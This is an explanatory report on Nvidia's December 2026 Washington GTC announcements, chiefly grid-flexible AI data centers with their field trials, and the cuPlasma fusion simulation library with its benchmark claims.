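# Nvidia's December 2026 US projects in energy, robotics, wireless sensing, fusion, healthcare and quantum computing

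## What Nvidia announced in Washington on 1 December 2026

Nvidia is an American company that designs computer chips, chiefly the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run much of today's artificial intelligence. It presents new products and trains developers to use them at a series of conferences called GTC, short for GPU Technology Conference. The 2026 Washington edition opened with workshops on 30 November, followed by a conference and exhibition from 1 to 3 December at the Ronald Reagan Building and International Trade Center and other venues across the city. Nvidia (2026) invited policymakers, public-sector staff, developers, researchers and industry partners on the event's page, *NVIDIA GTC Washington, D.C.* The event's stated theme was how "super intelligence" is speeding up American economic growth and scientific discovery. The Trump administration promotes that phrase, and Nvidia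 used it at this event roughly where it would otherwise have written "AI".

At the previous Washington GTC, in October 2025, Nvidia mostly announced machines. *NVIDIA and Partners Build America's AI Infrastructure* (Nvidia, 2025) listed seven new systems for the Argonne and Los Alamos national laboratories and a research center in Virginia. The 2026 announcements are more about what other organizations are doing, or intend to do, with such machines.

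Nvidia put out several press releases on 1 December. This report covers the projects announced in *NVIDIA Accelerates US Leadership With Infrastructure Across Energy, Robotics, Healthcare and Quantum Research*. A companion release, *NVIDIA and Partners Expand US Manufacturing*, covers the production of computing systems in the United States and the related jobs. The same day, Nvidia also announced the Vera RTX PRO Server for AI agents, an agreement with SpaceX on data centers in orbit and a multi-year agreement to pair its GPUs with Cerebras's very large chips, 杨 (2026) reported in *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* for the Chinese outlet DoNews.

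### The five points of the release

Nvidia opened the main release with a five-point summary. In plainer words:

1. Energy: Nvidia and unnamed "energy leaders" are working on data centers that adjust their power demand to the state of the grid. New Nvidia software also simulates the extreme conditions that fusion researchers study.
2. Wireless networks: AI Aerial, Nvidia's technology for 5G and future 6G mobile networks, helps connected robots from Highway 9 Networks find their way around car factories. The operator T-Mobile, the equipment maker Nokia and the events company AEG are using it at live events.
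3. Robotics: Aigen, Agility, Boston Dynamics, Rovex and Skild AI are building robots with Nvidia's open robotics platform, for work in farming, manufacturing, logistics, construction and healthcare.
4. Healthcare: Verily Health offers Verily Pre, a controlled environment in which scientists can develop AI agents for research. Nvidia has also begun a collaboration with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a federal funding agency, on medical robots that act autonomously.
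5. Quantum computing: Nvidia reports a "breakthrough" in correcting the errors of quantum computers, and ties it to targets that the US Department of Energy has set. The work ran on Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 language processing units, which are chips built for fast and predictable AI responses.

The five points cover six fields because the first includes both fusion and power management. None of the points gives a date or a performance figure. The verbs are also vague. Nvidia wrote that its technology is "enabling" Highway 9's robots to navigate factories, which sounds like an established service, whereas 杨 describes Highway 9 as testing private 5G and nearby AI computing in automotive plants.

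In the release, Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, gave one argument for the work in all six fields: "Computing infrastructure is an engine of American productivity." He argued that Nvidia and its partners build the infrastructure in America, science and industry use it to make breakthroughs, and those breakthroughs strengthen the economy.

In a press briefing before the event he put more weight on the construction of data centers. *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy* (Takahashi, 2026) quotes him as saying that super intelligence is "reindustrializing America", and reports the growth and jobs that Buck credited to data centers. Those claims are separate from claims about productivity, which is what people produce per hour of work. Spending on a data center adds to economic activity at once, whether or not the people who later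 use the machines get more done in an hour. The projects in the release can only be evidence about whether those users get more done.

### The terms Nvidia uses

Every computer has a central processing unit, or CPU, a general-purpose chip with a modest number of cores that each carry out long and varied sequences of instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores that work in parallel. Nvidia's current Rubin GPU has 28,672 of them in 224 groups, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores*. This design helps when a problem breaks into many similar pieces, as in a physics simulation that divides space into small cells and applies the same equations to each one. It helps much less when each step of a calculation depends on the one before.

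Software must be written to suit the chip before it can use all those cores. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing such software, and CUDA-X is its collection of libraries, ready-made code that other programs can use for particular calculations. The newest library, cuPlasma, calculates how plasma, an electrically charged state of matter, responds to magnetic fields and radiation. 钛媒体's *英伟达推出cuPlasma计算库，加速核聚变研究及新能源开发* describes it as part of CUDA-X and of Nvidia's work for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program to speed up science with AI and advanced computing.

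Nvidia uses "platform" to mean a bundle of processors, libraries, AI models and reference designs for one kind of work. A partner that "uses the platform" may have bought racks of processors or may have downloaded free code, such as Aerial Sense, Nvidia's new open-source collection of tools for detecting objects with mobile-network signals. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of how much a partner has committed.

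Nvidia uses the term "AI factory" for a data center built to train and run AI models. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, calls AI factories "the infrastructure of the intelligence era" and a few lines later refers simply to data centers. DSX is the platform for designing, building and operating AI factories, including their power use. The word "factory" can be ambiguous in these announcements because Nvidia's partners also work in ordinary factories, where people make cars or assemble servers.

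Physical AI is Nvidia's term for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. Nvidia applies it to more than obvious examples such as robots and vehicles. *NVIDIA Advances Wireless Networks as Platforms for Physical AI* (Velayutham, 2026) also covers a radio network that detects and tracks moving objects, and services for fans in a stadium.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source*, lists reading files, running tools and writing code among the things agents do. Because such an agent can also do damage, Nvidia offers OpenShell, which runs it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, under rules that the user sets. In Delgado's example, a developer lets an agent edit and test code freely in one project folder while blocking its access to the rest of the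 computer. OpenShell also appears in the healthcare point of the release, because Verily wants research agents that work within set limits.

### How far a project has got

On its event page, Nvidia promised sessions on "real products and deployments across every industry". "Deployment" can mean almost anything from a signed plan to a system people depend on every day, so this report labels each case as planned, under development, on trial, in regular use, or a finished benchmark.

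Nvidia and Northeastern University are planning Colosseum 2.0, a facility for testing 6G technology. It has a design, but nobody can use it yet. The university expects it to serve up to 3,000 researchers in its first three years, 杨 reports.

Nvidia is still developing cuPlasma with the fusion companies Pacific Fusion and Inertia Enterprises and three national laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* (2026).

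A project on trial runs in a real setting, on a limited scale, so that its owners can find out whether it holds up. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does much of its business with the US government, is piloting shared network equipment at ten government field sites. The pilot includes three security exercises, Velayutham writes, and tries out 5G service, sensing and computing on one system. The live-events project belongs in this group as well, even though it runs on T-Mobile's actual network. Evertiq's *Nokia och Nvidia testar AI-RAN för fysisk AI på T-Mobiles nät* (2026) describes it as a test at Dignity Health Sports Park in Los Angeles, where the same equipment handles mobile connections, image analysis and autonomous robots. (AI-RAN is a radio access network, the part of a mobile network that talks to phones, with AI computing built in.)

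Good examples of regular use, where somebody relies on a product for ordinary work, are harder to find in the release's six fields. The best candidate is DSX. In *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC，英伟达高管力推“14天建成数据中心”*, 陈 (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that, according to Nvidia, the data-center developers Nebius, Nscale and Verrus are using DSX to match their computing to the available power. But the only result 陈 gives, a cut in GPU power use at Nscale, comes from an early test. A firmer example is outside the release. *NVIDIA and Wistron*, a case study Nvidia (2026) published in July, describes an $800 million factory in Fort Worth where the electronics manufacturer Wistron uses Nvidia's simulation software in producing AI hardware.

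Nvidia has a finished benchmark measuring how its cuPlasma software performed on a large three-dimensional simulation, but the software itself is not finished. Even a sound benchmark does not show whether any laboratory uses the program for its daily work.

### How to read a speed-up

Most of the numbers Nvidia published that day are speed-ups, which are the time a task took the old way divided by the time it takes the new way. Readers can interpret a speed-up only if they know the task, the hardware it ran on and the baseline, meaning what the new way was compared with.

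In the cuPlasma benchmark, 60 Rubin GPUs cut the time for a simulation with more than 2.2 billion cells from four months on 60 CPU-based systems to just over four days, according to Nvidia's account in EconoTimes. Four months is about 120 days, so the speed-up is roughly 30 times, as Nvidia states. The ratio does not account for price or power draw, which may differ between the two sets of hardware and would matter to a laboratory choosing between them. Nvidia also reports speed-ups of "up to" 60 times for two-dimensional simulations on a single GPU. That figure is a best case for a different task on different hardware, so it does not supersede the 30.

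Sometimes the baseline is Nvidia's own equipment. Delgado reports that eight linked DGX Spark desktop computers trained a small language model of 896.5 million parameters more than seven times as fast as one. Perfect sharing of the work would have made training eight times as fast, so the machines lost little speed by coordinating. A buyer can use this result to judge the benefit of linking DGX Sparks, but not to compare them with a competitor's product.

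Nvidia gives a speedup of up to 200 times for the Vera RTX PRO Server. 杨 points out that this is relative to a server with only conventional CPUs, and that it applies only to the part of an agent's work that CUDA-X libraries accelerate, such as simulation and data analysis. If an agent spends half its time on such work, making that half 200 times faster makes the whole job just under twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before (Amdahl's law).

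Nvidia's claim that Groq 3 LPX runs security models up to 20 times faster is based on its internal test of a model from the security firm CrowdStrike, according to 陈. The 1.4-fold gain for wireless sensing is Nvidia's own estimate, not a measured result, and refers to accuracy rather than speed.

Buck said that the DSX Pod, a data center in shipping containers that Foxconn is to build in Houston, shortens a job of about six months to 14 days. In 陈's report, six months is the time it takes to build such infrastructure conventionally, while 14 days is the best-case time from delivery to operation. Foxconn assembles and tests the equipment before delivery, so the two figures do not cover the same work, though the customer may well save months on site. The product is not due until early 2027.

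The Wistron case study has the widest gap between a speed-up and its practical effect. Nvidia reports 15,000 times faster simulations and 10% energy savings for the same factory. These figures can both be true because faster simulation lets engineers try far more options in a day, but the factory saves only as much energy as the best option allows.

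## Data centers that adjust their power use to the grid

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, so utilities build enough plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest. Their planners usually assume that a large data center will draw its full power during those hours. In Nvidia's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*, Varun Sivaram, founder of the startup Emerald AI, gives the example of a 500-megawatt data center that grid operators plan for as though it will always need all 500 megawatts.

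A flexible load is a customer that can reduce or delay its draw from the grid on request, by a set amount and for a set time. Nvidia says DSX helps AI factories become flexible loads.

Adjusting power use to the grid's needs is different from other ways of reducing what a site takes from the grid. Energy efficiency lowers the energy that each computation needs, at all hours. DSX has a separate feature for this, MaxLPS, which divides a fixed power budget among the GPUs to get the most work from it. Even a very efficient site may use its whole budget at the worst moment for the grid. On-site generation lets the computers keep running at full power while the site takes less from the grid. Batteries do the same until they run down and need recharging. In a forced disconnection, the grid operator cuts customers off to prevent a wider blackout, and the data center has little say.

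Parker counts batteries and on-site generators among the ways a data center can be flexible. That is reasonable from the grid's side, because pausing a job and discharging a battery both reduce the power drawn from the grid. But a battery would work just as well in a data center with another company's chips, so only slowing, moving or postponing computing work tests Nvidia's software.

If a site that draws 100 megawatts cuts its use by a quarter for three hours, the grid has to supply 25 megawatts less at any moment and 25 × 3 = 75 megawatt-hours less in total. A grid operator trying to get through a hot evening cares mainly about the 25 megawatts. Much of the 75 megawatt-hours may only be postponed, since paused jobs still have to run. If the site has idle GPUs and a connection that allows 110 megawatts, it can catch up in seven and a half hours by drawing an extra 10 megawatts. If it already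 runs at full capacity, it cannot catch up, and its queue of jobs stays about 45 minutes behind.

### From a grid signal to slower GPUs

DSX Flex is the software library that connects an AI factory to the grid. It responds to requests to cut demand, to price changes and to load-shedding orders, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA launches DSX platform to standardize AI factory infrastructure and grid interaction*. The most detailed accounts of what happens next come from Emerald AI, whose Conductor software works with DSX Flex. Nvidia's venture arm has invested in Emerald AI. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, describe a sequence that goes roughly like this:

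1. The utility sends a request that gives the size of the cut, its start and duration, and how quickly power should fall and rise. Some requests come minutes ahead and others with no warning.
2. Conductor looks up which jobs are running and how much delay each one tolerates.
3. It predicts how much power each possible change would save, then picks a combination that meets the target.
4. Sensors in the GPUs and meters on the racks report the actual power, and Conductor corrects its course.
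5. When the event ends, power rises again and the postponed jobs resume.

For the third step, Conductor has three controls within a single site. It can cap the power of each GPU, which makes the chip run slower. It can pause a job after saving a checkpoint (a copy of the job's state) so that little work is lost. It can also keep the job running on fewer GPUs. Capping takes effect almost at once and slows many jobs only a little at first, but the slowdown grows as the cap gets lower. Pausing cuts power steeply but stops the job completely.

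Operators must also decide which jobs to slow when they cut power. In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) sorted jobs into four tiers, which allowed average slowdowns of zero, 10%, 25% and 50% over three to six hours. They tested a "greedy" policy that starts with the most flexible jobs and a "fair" policy that spreads the slowdown in proportion to what each job allows. Greedy pausing affected the fewest jobs, while fair capping kept average speed highest.

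### The field trials

Colangelo and colleagues ran the first trial in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, set the requirements. For three hours during each utility's peak, the cluster had to use 25% less power than its average, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up. Afterwards, it had to stay below its earlier level so that catching up on work did not create a new peak. Conductor met the requirements on both days. In a re-enactment of California's August 2020 power emergency, it cut power use by 15% and then by a further 10%.

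The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in all, and reports that every experiment met its power target without slowing any job more than its tier allowed. This is a good result for the control software, but it covers a small amount of power. At 400 watts each, 256 GPUs draw about 100 kilowatts, so the cut was about 25 kilowatts. The researchers had measured each job's behavior beforehand, and they chose the mix of jobs and the tiers themselves, with advice from industry. In their four mixes, between 56% and 100% of the machines ran jobs that could be slowed.

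Emerald AI and its partners made the next trials harder in several ways. In one, they tried moving work instead of delaying it. During a winter peak for the utility Dominion Energy, they rerouted 10% of a language model's live requests from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois, as Williams and colleagues report. This relieves one grid but adds load to another, so it helps only if the second has power to spare. Moving 10% of the requests also may not cut the Virginia cluster's power use by 10%, because GPUs draw considerable power even when idle.

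The partners ran the London trial in December 2025 and published the results in 2026. They used a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs at a site owned by the cloud company Nebius. Over five days, the British grid company National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US nonprofit, sent the cluster 22 requests based on real incidents. One simulated the surge in demand of about a gigawatt when viewers put their kettles on at half-time in a Euro 2020 match. Another, sent without warning, simulated the sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. Other requests were for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours. Williams and colleagues report that the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets and that the highest-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed.

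This was a better test than Phoenix because Conductor did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish, and because the team checked power at the racks, whereas Phoenix had relied on the GPUs' own readings. Steve Smith of National Grid says in Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* that the London tests covered all the computing equipment, but this excludes the cooling plant.

In March 2026, Emerald AI announced another trial, in Hillsboro, Oregon, with the utility Portland General Electric. The company calls it the largest so far but does not give the cluster's size. Conductor ran with the full set of DSX software on Grace Blackwell Ultra machines. The utility's requests included a 20% cut in power use during freezing rain, cuts of at least 25% for six hours or more on three consecutive days, and a response lasting 24 hours.

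The Phoenix trial has the strongest publication record because its results appeared in the journal *Nature Energy*. The Oregon results come from a press release. Emerald AI, which sells the software, led all of these trials, but utilities or EPRI took part in each. The consistent results across different chips and sites are strong evidence that the software can control a cluster's power. It is less clear whether a large commercial data center could cut its power use by as much.

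### The companies and sites involved

Nvidia's December summary does not name its "energy leaders". Apart from the use of DSX at Nebius, Nscale and Verrus, the named energy projects date from before December:

- Aurora, in Manassas, Virginia, is a 96-megawatt data center that Digital Realty is building. The other partners are Nvidia, Emerald AI, EPRI and PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. In October 2025 S&P Global (2025) reported an opening date in the first half of 2026. A later Nvidia post has it "set to open this year". Status: under development.
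- In Santa Clara, California, the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, is working with Nvidia and Emerald AI to vary the power of one of Nvidia's own data centers. The pilot covers several megawatts. Status: on trial.
- AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra appear as partners in Nvidia's *Efficiency at Scale*, about an energy conference in March 2026. The power producers among the partners undertook to "evaluate" ways of supplying flexible AI factories, according to Solarbe's *Nvidia and Emerald AI join hands with energy companies*. Status: planned, at most.

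Aurora is the most important of these because it is more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) describes it as the software's first commercial rollout and the first site built to a planned industry certification for flexible power. If it works as intended, it will show how a whole building, including its cooling, responds when the jobs belong to many different users, which the trials could not show.

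The power producers' part is different. In its March announcement, Nvidia proposed that new AI factories start up on generators and batteries next to the site, as "bridge power" until the grid connection is ready, and later use the same equipment to supply the grid. Such a site could greatly adjust how much power it draws from the grid without slowing any computing jobs.

Google is also pursuing this approach. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites Google's announcement that it had signed contracts for 1 gigawatt of data center demand response, the industry's term for cutting power use on request. A signed contract is a stronger commitment than a pilot or an evaluation.

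### Work that cannot wait, long heat waves and lost revenue

Some computing, such as answering a chatbot user's question, has to happen immediately. In Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues put real-time services in the tier with no slowdown, which they list as a limitation. The London mix consisted of training, fine-tuning and batch jobs, so its "high-priority" work was not live traffic either. The main evidence for real-time services is the Virginia trial, which moved only a tenth of the requests.

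*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) gives the best available estimate of how much of a real data center's work can wait, using 185 days of records from 155,410 GPUs owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Li estimates that the fleet drew about 55.8 megawatts on average, including cooling and other overheads. Low-priority jobs, which an operator could stop immediately, accounted for 6 megawatts. Stopping them would save only 3.55 megawatts, or about 6% of the total, because the idle GPUs would still draw power.

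A utility also needs to know how large a cut it can count on, which is less than the average. Li calculates the cut that would have been available from at least 95% of starting times: 2.51 megawatts for one hour, 2.32 for four hours and 1.95 for a full day. Scaled up to the 100-megawatt site, the four-hour cut is about 4 megawatts, far short of 25.

These figures probably understate the most that software could do. Li leaves out high-priority training and batch work, which took up a third of the computing power and which Conductor might well slow down or pause. Li also considers only stopping jobs, not capping the power of GPUs that keep working. The records contain no electricity readings, so all the power figures come from a model. Still, the gap between 4% and 25% is large, and much of it depends on whether job owners agree to delays. The trials show what is possible if the owners of most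 jobs agree, while Li's figures are closer to what Alibaba's users had already marked as unimportant.

Long heat waves are harder to handle because air conditioning can raise demand for several afternoons in a row while postponed jobs pile up. A three-hour trial is a poor test of this. Oregon's three-day exercise, which re-enacted the record heat of June 2021, is a more direct test, but Emerald AI has not said how far behind the delayed jobs fell or how deep the 24-hour cut was. Li's estimates fall by about a fifth between one hour and 24, which suggests that long events are a real but manageable problem for the small share of work that can stop at all.

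Owners who rent out GPUs lose revenue or have to compensate customers when the GPUs slow down. Colangelo and colleagues expect customers to accept the flexible tiers in return for lower prices or better access to computing, and utilities to pay for this flexibility. Their trial did not test either expectation because it did not affect any paying customer's work.

The owner's best reason to agree is probably an earlier grid connection. According to Li, a large campus can be ready in about two years, while the substations and transmission lines it needs can take five to ten. Suppose a site gets connected three years sooner by promising to cut a quarter of its power for up to 200 hours a year. It gains some 26,000 hours of operation and gives up the equivalent of at most 50 full-power hours each year. Almost any owner would accept those terms. Once the site is connected, though, the owner only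 loses by cutting power and has a reason to do it as little as possible, so the promise has to be enforceable. The alliance of Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI that Parker describes wants the obligations fixed before a site connects, and Texas has already passed a law with reliability requirements for large loads.

### How much room the grid has

In February 2025 Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University published *Rethinking Load Growth*, which estimates how much new demand the US grid could absorb if new customers briefly cut their power use when the grid was strained. The estimate relies on the spare capacity that plants and lines built for peak demand have for most of the year. According to Colangelo and colleagues' summary of the research, data centers that cut power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 gigawatts of new data center capacity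 without extensive new generation or transmission. Emerald AI uses the same 100-gigawatt figure in its publicity.

The summary wrongly describes 200 hours as "far less than 1% of the time". A year has 8,760 hours, so 200 hours is 2.3% of it. The energy given up is below 1%, since cutting power by a quarter for 200 hours saves about 0.6% of what a site running at full power would use in a year.

The 100 gigawatts is also an upper figure that depends on several conditions. Sites with that much capacity would still draw 75 gigawatts after cutting by a quarter, so the grid needs enough spare capacity to supply 75 gigawatts even when demand is near its limit. All the sites in a region would have to respond together. If the dependable cut from software is nearer to Li's 4% than to 25%, batteries and generators would have to supply most of the difference. Even if there is enough capacity nationally,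 the lines to a particular town may have none left.

Even so, there is a strong case that flexibility speeds up connections. If planners can rely on a data center to cut its power use when the grid is most strained, it may not have to wait for upgrades needed only for those hours. Baglino, Troy and colleagues (2026) go further in *3 principles to make AI data centers good grid citizens*, arguing that well-planned data centers can make the whole electric system more resilient and affordable. They work for Nvidia, Emerald AI, the power producer Invenergy and the equipment company Heron Power, all of which stand to gain from faster connections.

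The main objection is that flexibility hardly changes how much electricity data centers use. Sites would give up only 0.6% of a year's energy, and they would use some of that later to run postponed work. If 100 gigawatts of new sites ran at full power outside those cuts, they would use about 870 terawatt-hours a year. US data centers used an estimated 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, so the new sites would add more than a fifth to national consumption. Existing power plants might have the capacity for much of this, but they would have to run for many more hours and burn more fuel. Fusion, the other half of Nvidia's case on energy, won't help meet this demand in the near term.

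Local costs are similar. The substation and lines that serve a 100-megawatt site have to carry 100 megawatts on every ordinary day, whatever happens in the other 200 hours. Flexibility can save money on power plants and long-distance lines that many customers share. Parker's alliance wants connection charges to reflect these savings, which would mean lower charges for flexible data centers. The benefit to nearby households depends on how regulators divide the remaining costs, which is unsettled. *Beyond the Demand Forecast* (Patel, 2026) lists who pays among the open questions at an October industry conference on powering data centers.

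## Simulating fusion plasma on Nvidia processors

A fusion reaction joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy, as happens in the sun. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet, and Nvidia's software is for the research needed before one can.

Most projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Wurzel (2026), in *Plasma physics progress towards fusion energy*, describes the reaction as a rearrangement of the two nuclei into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron carries away about 80% of the energy, so a power plant would have to catch it in the surrounding structure and use the heat.

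Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed. In practice, the fuel has to reach around 100 million degrees Celsius. At much lower temperatures, electrons separate from the nuclei and the fuel becomes plasma. The plasma loses heat through radiation and turbulence, and it cools quickly if it touches a wall. For fusion to release as much energy as the heating uses, the plasma has to be hot and dense enough and keep its heat for long enough. A very dense plasma needs to keep its heat for only a very short time.

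Researchers simulate these conditions because experiments are scarce and hard to observe. A large fusion machine can cost billions of dollars, and many teams share it. In a laser experiment, the fuel burns for less than a billionth of a second. A team can simulate many designs and reserve its machine time for the best ones. If the experiment's result differs from the simulation's, the team can rerun the simulation to find out why.

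### Three ways to confine a plasma

In magnetic confinement, magnets keep a thin plasma away from the chamber walls for seconds or longer. The most common machine for this is the tokamak, which has a doughnut-shaped chamber. Its magnetic fields guide charged particles around the chamber, but swirling eddies still carry heat from the core to the edge, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Fusion's 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts* (2026) explains.

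Laser-driven fusion uses tiny amounts of very dense fuel. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its inner wall. The wall gives off X-rays, which blast away the surface of a peppercorn-sized fuel capsule. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward, and the fuel burns before it can fly apart.

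Pacific Fusion, a California company, also wants to compress small targets, but with electrical pulses. A huge current passes through the target for about a ten-millionth of a second, and its magnetic field squeezes the fuel. Such a machine can put more of its electricity into the target than today's big lasers can. Both methods have to squeeze the target very evenly, because small bumps on it grow as it shrinks.

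A tokamak simulation may have to follow slow heat leaks over a whole experiment, whereas a target simulation follows a violent compression with intense radiation. Pacific Fusion and Inertia Enterprises, the two companies developing cuPlasma with Nvidia, both work on compressing targets. The library's speed on such problems is weak evidence of how fast a tokamak simulation would run.

### What cuPlasma computes

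Nvidia introduced cuPlasma in a blog post of 1 December, *NVIDIA Expands Its Genesis Mission Work With New Fusion Technology*. Its focus on magnetic fields and radiation fits what physicists call radiation magnetohydrodynamics, which treats a plasma as a fluid that conducts electricity. Programs of that type generally work as follows:

1. They divide space into cells and store the density, temperature, velocity and magnetic field in each one.
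2. They calculate how pressure and magnetic forces push the plasma, and how much matter and energy moves between neighboring cells.
3. They calculate how much radiation the plasma in each cell gives off and absorbs.
4. They update every cell, move forward by a tiny step in time and start again.

The repetition suits GPUs, but each cell depends on its neighbors. When a simulation is too big for one GPU, each GPU handles a block of cells and has to exchange border values with other GPUs at every step.

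cuPlasma is a library, so a laboratory that already has a simulation program has to build the library into that program and then check that the results still agree with experiments. Like the rest of CUDA-X, cuPlasma is for Nvidia's GPUs. That limits its use at Livermore, whose largest supercomputer, El Capitan, uses AMD chips.

### Checking the benchmark

In Nvidia's main benchmark, 60 Rubin GPUs finished a three-dimensional simulation about 30 times as fast as 60 CPU-based systems, in just over four days instead of four months. Its 2.2 billion cells, about 37 million per GPU, would form a cube about 1,300 cells wide. Researchers often want smaller cells, because coarse ones blur the small bumps that can ruin a compression. But halving the cell width requires eight times as many cells and usually time steps half as long, which makes 16 times as much work. A 30-fold speed-up therefore allows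 cells a little less than half as wide in the same four months, if the GPUs have enough memory. A team that is happy with its present cell size would benefit more, since it could run about 30 versions of a design in the time that one used to take.

The speed-up of up to 60 times on a single GPU is for two-dimensional simulations. These assume that the target is symmetrical, often around an axis, so they need only a slice. With 1,300 cells along each side, the slice has 1.7 million cells, while a three-dimensional grid would have 2.2 billion. Designers can run many two-dimensional simulations and then check a few promising designs in three dimensions. The two-dimensional simulations miss any unevenness around the axis.

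The third published figure is an efficiency of up to 95% when the software runs across several processors and computing systems, according to EconoTimes. At 95%, 60 GPUs do as much work as 57 that lose no time coordinating. This is very good if a fixed problem is split among more and more GPUs, because each then has less to calculate between exchanges of data. It is easier to achieve if the problem grows with the number of GPUs. EconoTimes does not report which kind of test Nvidia used or how many GPUs it involved. A 5% loss is far too small to explain why the speed-up is 60 in two dimensions and 30 in three, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks or the baselines.

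The most important gap in the comparison is the poorly specified baseline. A "CPU-based system" could be a server with one processor or several, and it could be new or five years old. The program it ran matters just as much. If Nvidia ran older code that nobody had tuned for modern CPUs, part of the 30-fold gain comes from better programming.

The missing figures for cost and energy may well favor Nvidia. The CPU run took about 60 × 120 = 7,200 system-days, and the GPU run took roughly 245 GPU-days. The GPU run would be cheaper unless a day on one GPU, including its share of the server, cost more than about 29 times as much as a day on one CPU system. If each GPU and its share of the server drew three times as much power as a CPU system, the GPU run would use about a tenth of the energy.

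Many laboratories would find a comparison with other GPU programs more useful. Fusion researchers have been moving their codes to GPUs for years, and a team that has already done so won't get another 30-fold gain from cuPlasma. The published benchmark doesn't measure how much such a team would gain. New hardware will also change the numbers. TechSpot reports that Nvidia is building Rubin HPC, a scientific-simulation chip with more than 50,000 cores.

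### What each partner is doing

Nvidia's post gives most of the partners a task of their own, as EconoTimes summarizes it. Nearly all of this work is under development.

Nvidia and Pacific Fusion are working on software to simulate fusion targets, which is the closest match to what cuPlasma does. Pacific Fusion has already used Nvidia software to turn simulation data into three-dimensional pictures, though this is a much smaller achievement than predicting how a target will behave.

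Inertia Enterprises wants to build a laser-driven power plant based on the approach of the National Ignition Facility. EconoTimes lists it among the developers of cuPlasma but reports no separate task for the company. Fast target simulations would clearly be useful to Inertia, because a power plant needs enormous numbers of cheap targets, and each change to the target design requires new calculations.

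Lawrence Livermore and Nvidia are working on calculations of how laser light travels at the National Ignition Facility. Plasma fills the metal cylinder during the pulse and bends the beams on their way to the wall, and where beams cross, one can pass energy to another. If too much light lands in one place, the X-rays push harder on one side of the capsule. Programs can follow the light as a large number of rays, which GPUs handle well. Nvidia says faster calculations could allow more detailed simulations and help researchers refine how the laser's power rises and falls during a pulse.

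The work at Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory concerns instabilities, in which a small disturbance in the plasma grows until it disrupts the fusion reaction. In a tokamak, the worst instabilities can end the experiment and release the plasma's energy onto the walls within thousandths of a second. In January, the laboratory began leading STELLAR-AI, a larger Genesis Mission project that uses AI to speed up detailed fusion simulations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research* (2026).

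Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina is modeling the physics of the fusion fuel cycle. A fusion power plant will burn only part of the tritium it puts into the plasma, so it has to recover the rest from the exhaust, purify it and reuse it. It also has to make new tritium. Much of this happens in pipes, pumps and metal walls rather than in the plasma, so Savannah River's problem is quite different from the one in the benchmark.

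### The digital twin of SPARC

A digital twin is a model of one real machine that takes in data from that machine. In *NVIDIA and General Atomics Advance Commercial Fusion Energy*, Nvidia describes the digital twin of DIII-D, a tokamak that General Atomics operates in San Diego. The twin combines sensor readings with physics simulations, engineering models and AI models. The tokamak's 700 scientists, from 100 organizations, can use it to test settings before running an experiment.

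The digital twin Nvidia mentioned on 1 December is for SPARC, a tokamak Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Devens, Massachusetts. The company has worked on the twin with Nvidia and the German industrial company Siemens since at least January, when Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026) described the aim as an easy way to run simulations and compare them with experimental results. Engineers use Siemens tools to design SPARC and manage its data. They can then import the designs into a three-dimensional model that uses Nvidia's Omniverse software, and add conventional and AI-accelerated models of the plasma, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion*.

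In October the project became larger and more ambitious when it joined the second phase of the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve new awards for this phase. Antipov (2026) reports in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads the collaboration, which includes four national laboratories, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, General Atomics and the engineering software company Synopsys.

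SPARC will run in pulses. Before each one, physicists have to choose the heating, the magnetic fields and many other settings. The partners want the twin to forecast a full pulse in less than 20 minutes, so that the team can use the forecast to set up the next pulse. Antipov describes a cycle along these lines:

1. Three established programs calculate different parts of the plasma's behavior. M3D-C1 covers large instabilities, TRANSP covers the movement of heat and particles, and XGC covers turbulence, especially near the edge.
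2. The partners train faster AI models on the results of such calculations and on data from past experiments. For a given set of conditions, these models estimate the outcome without working through all the physics again.
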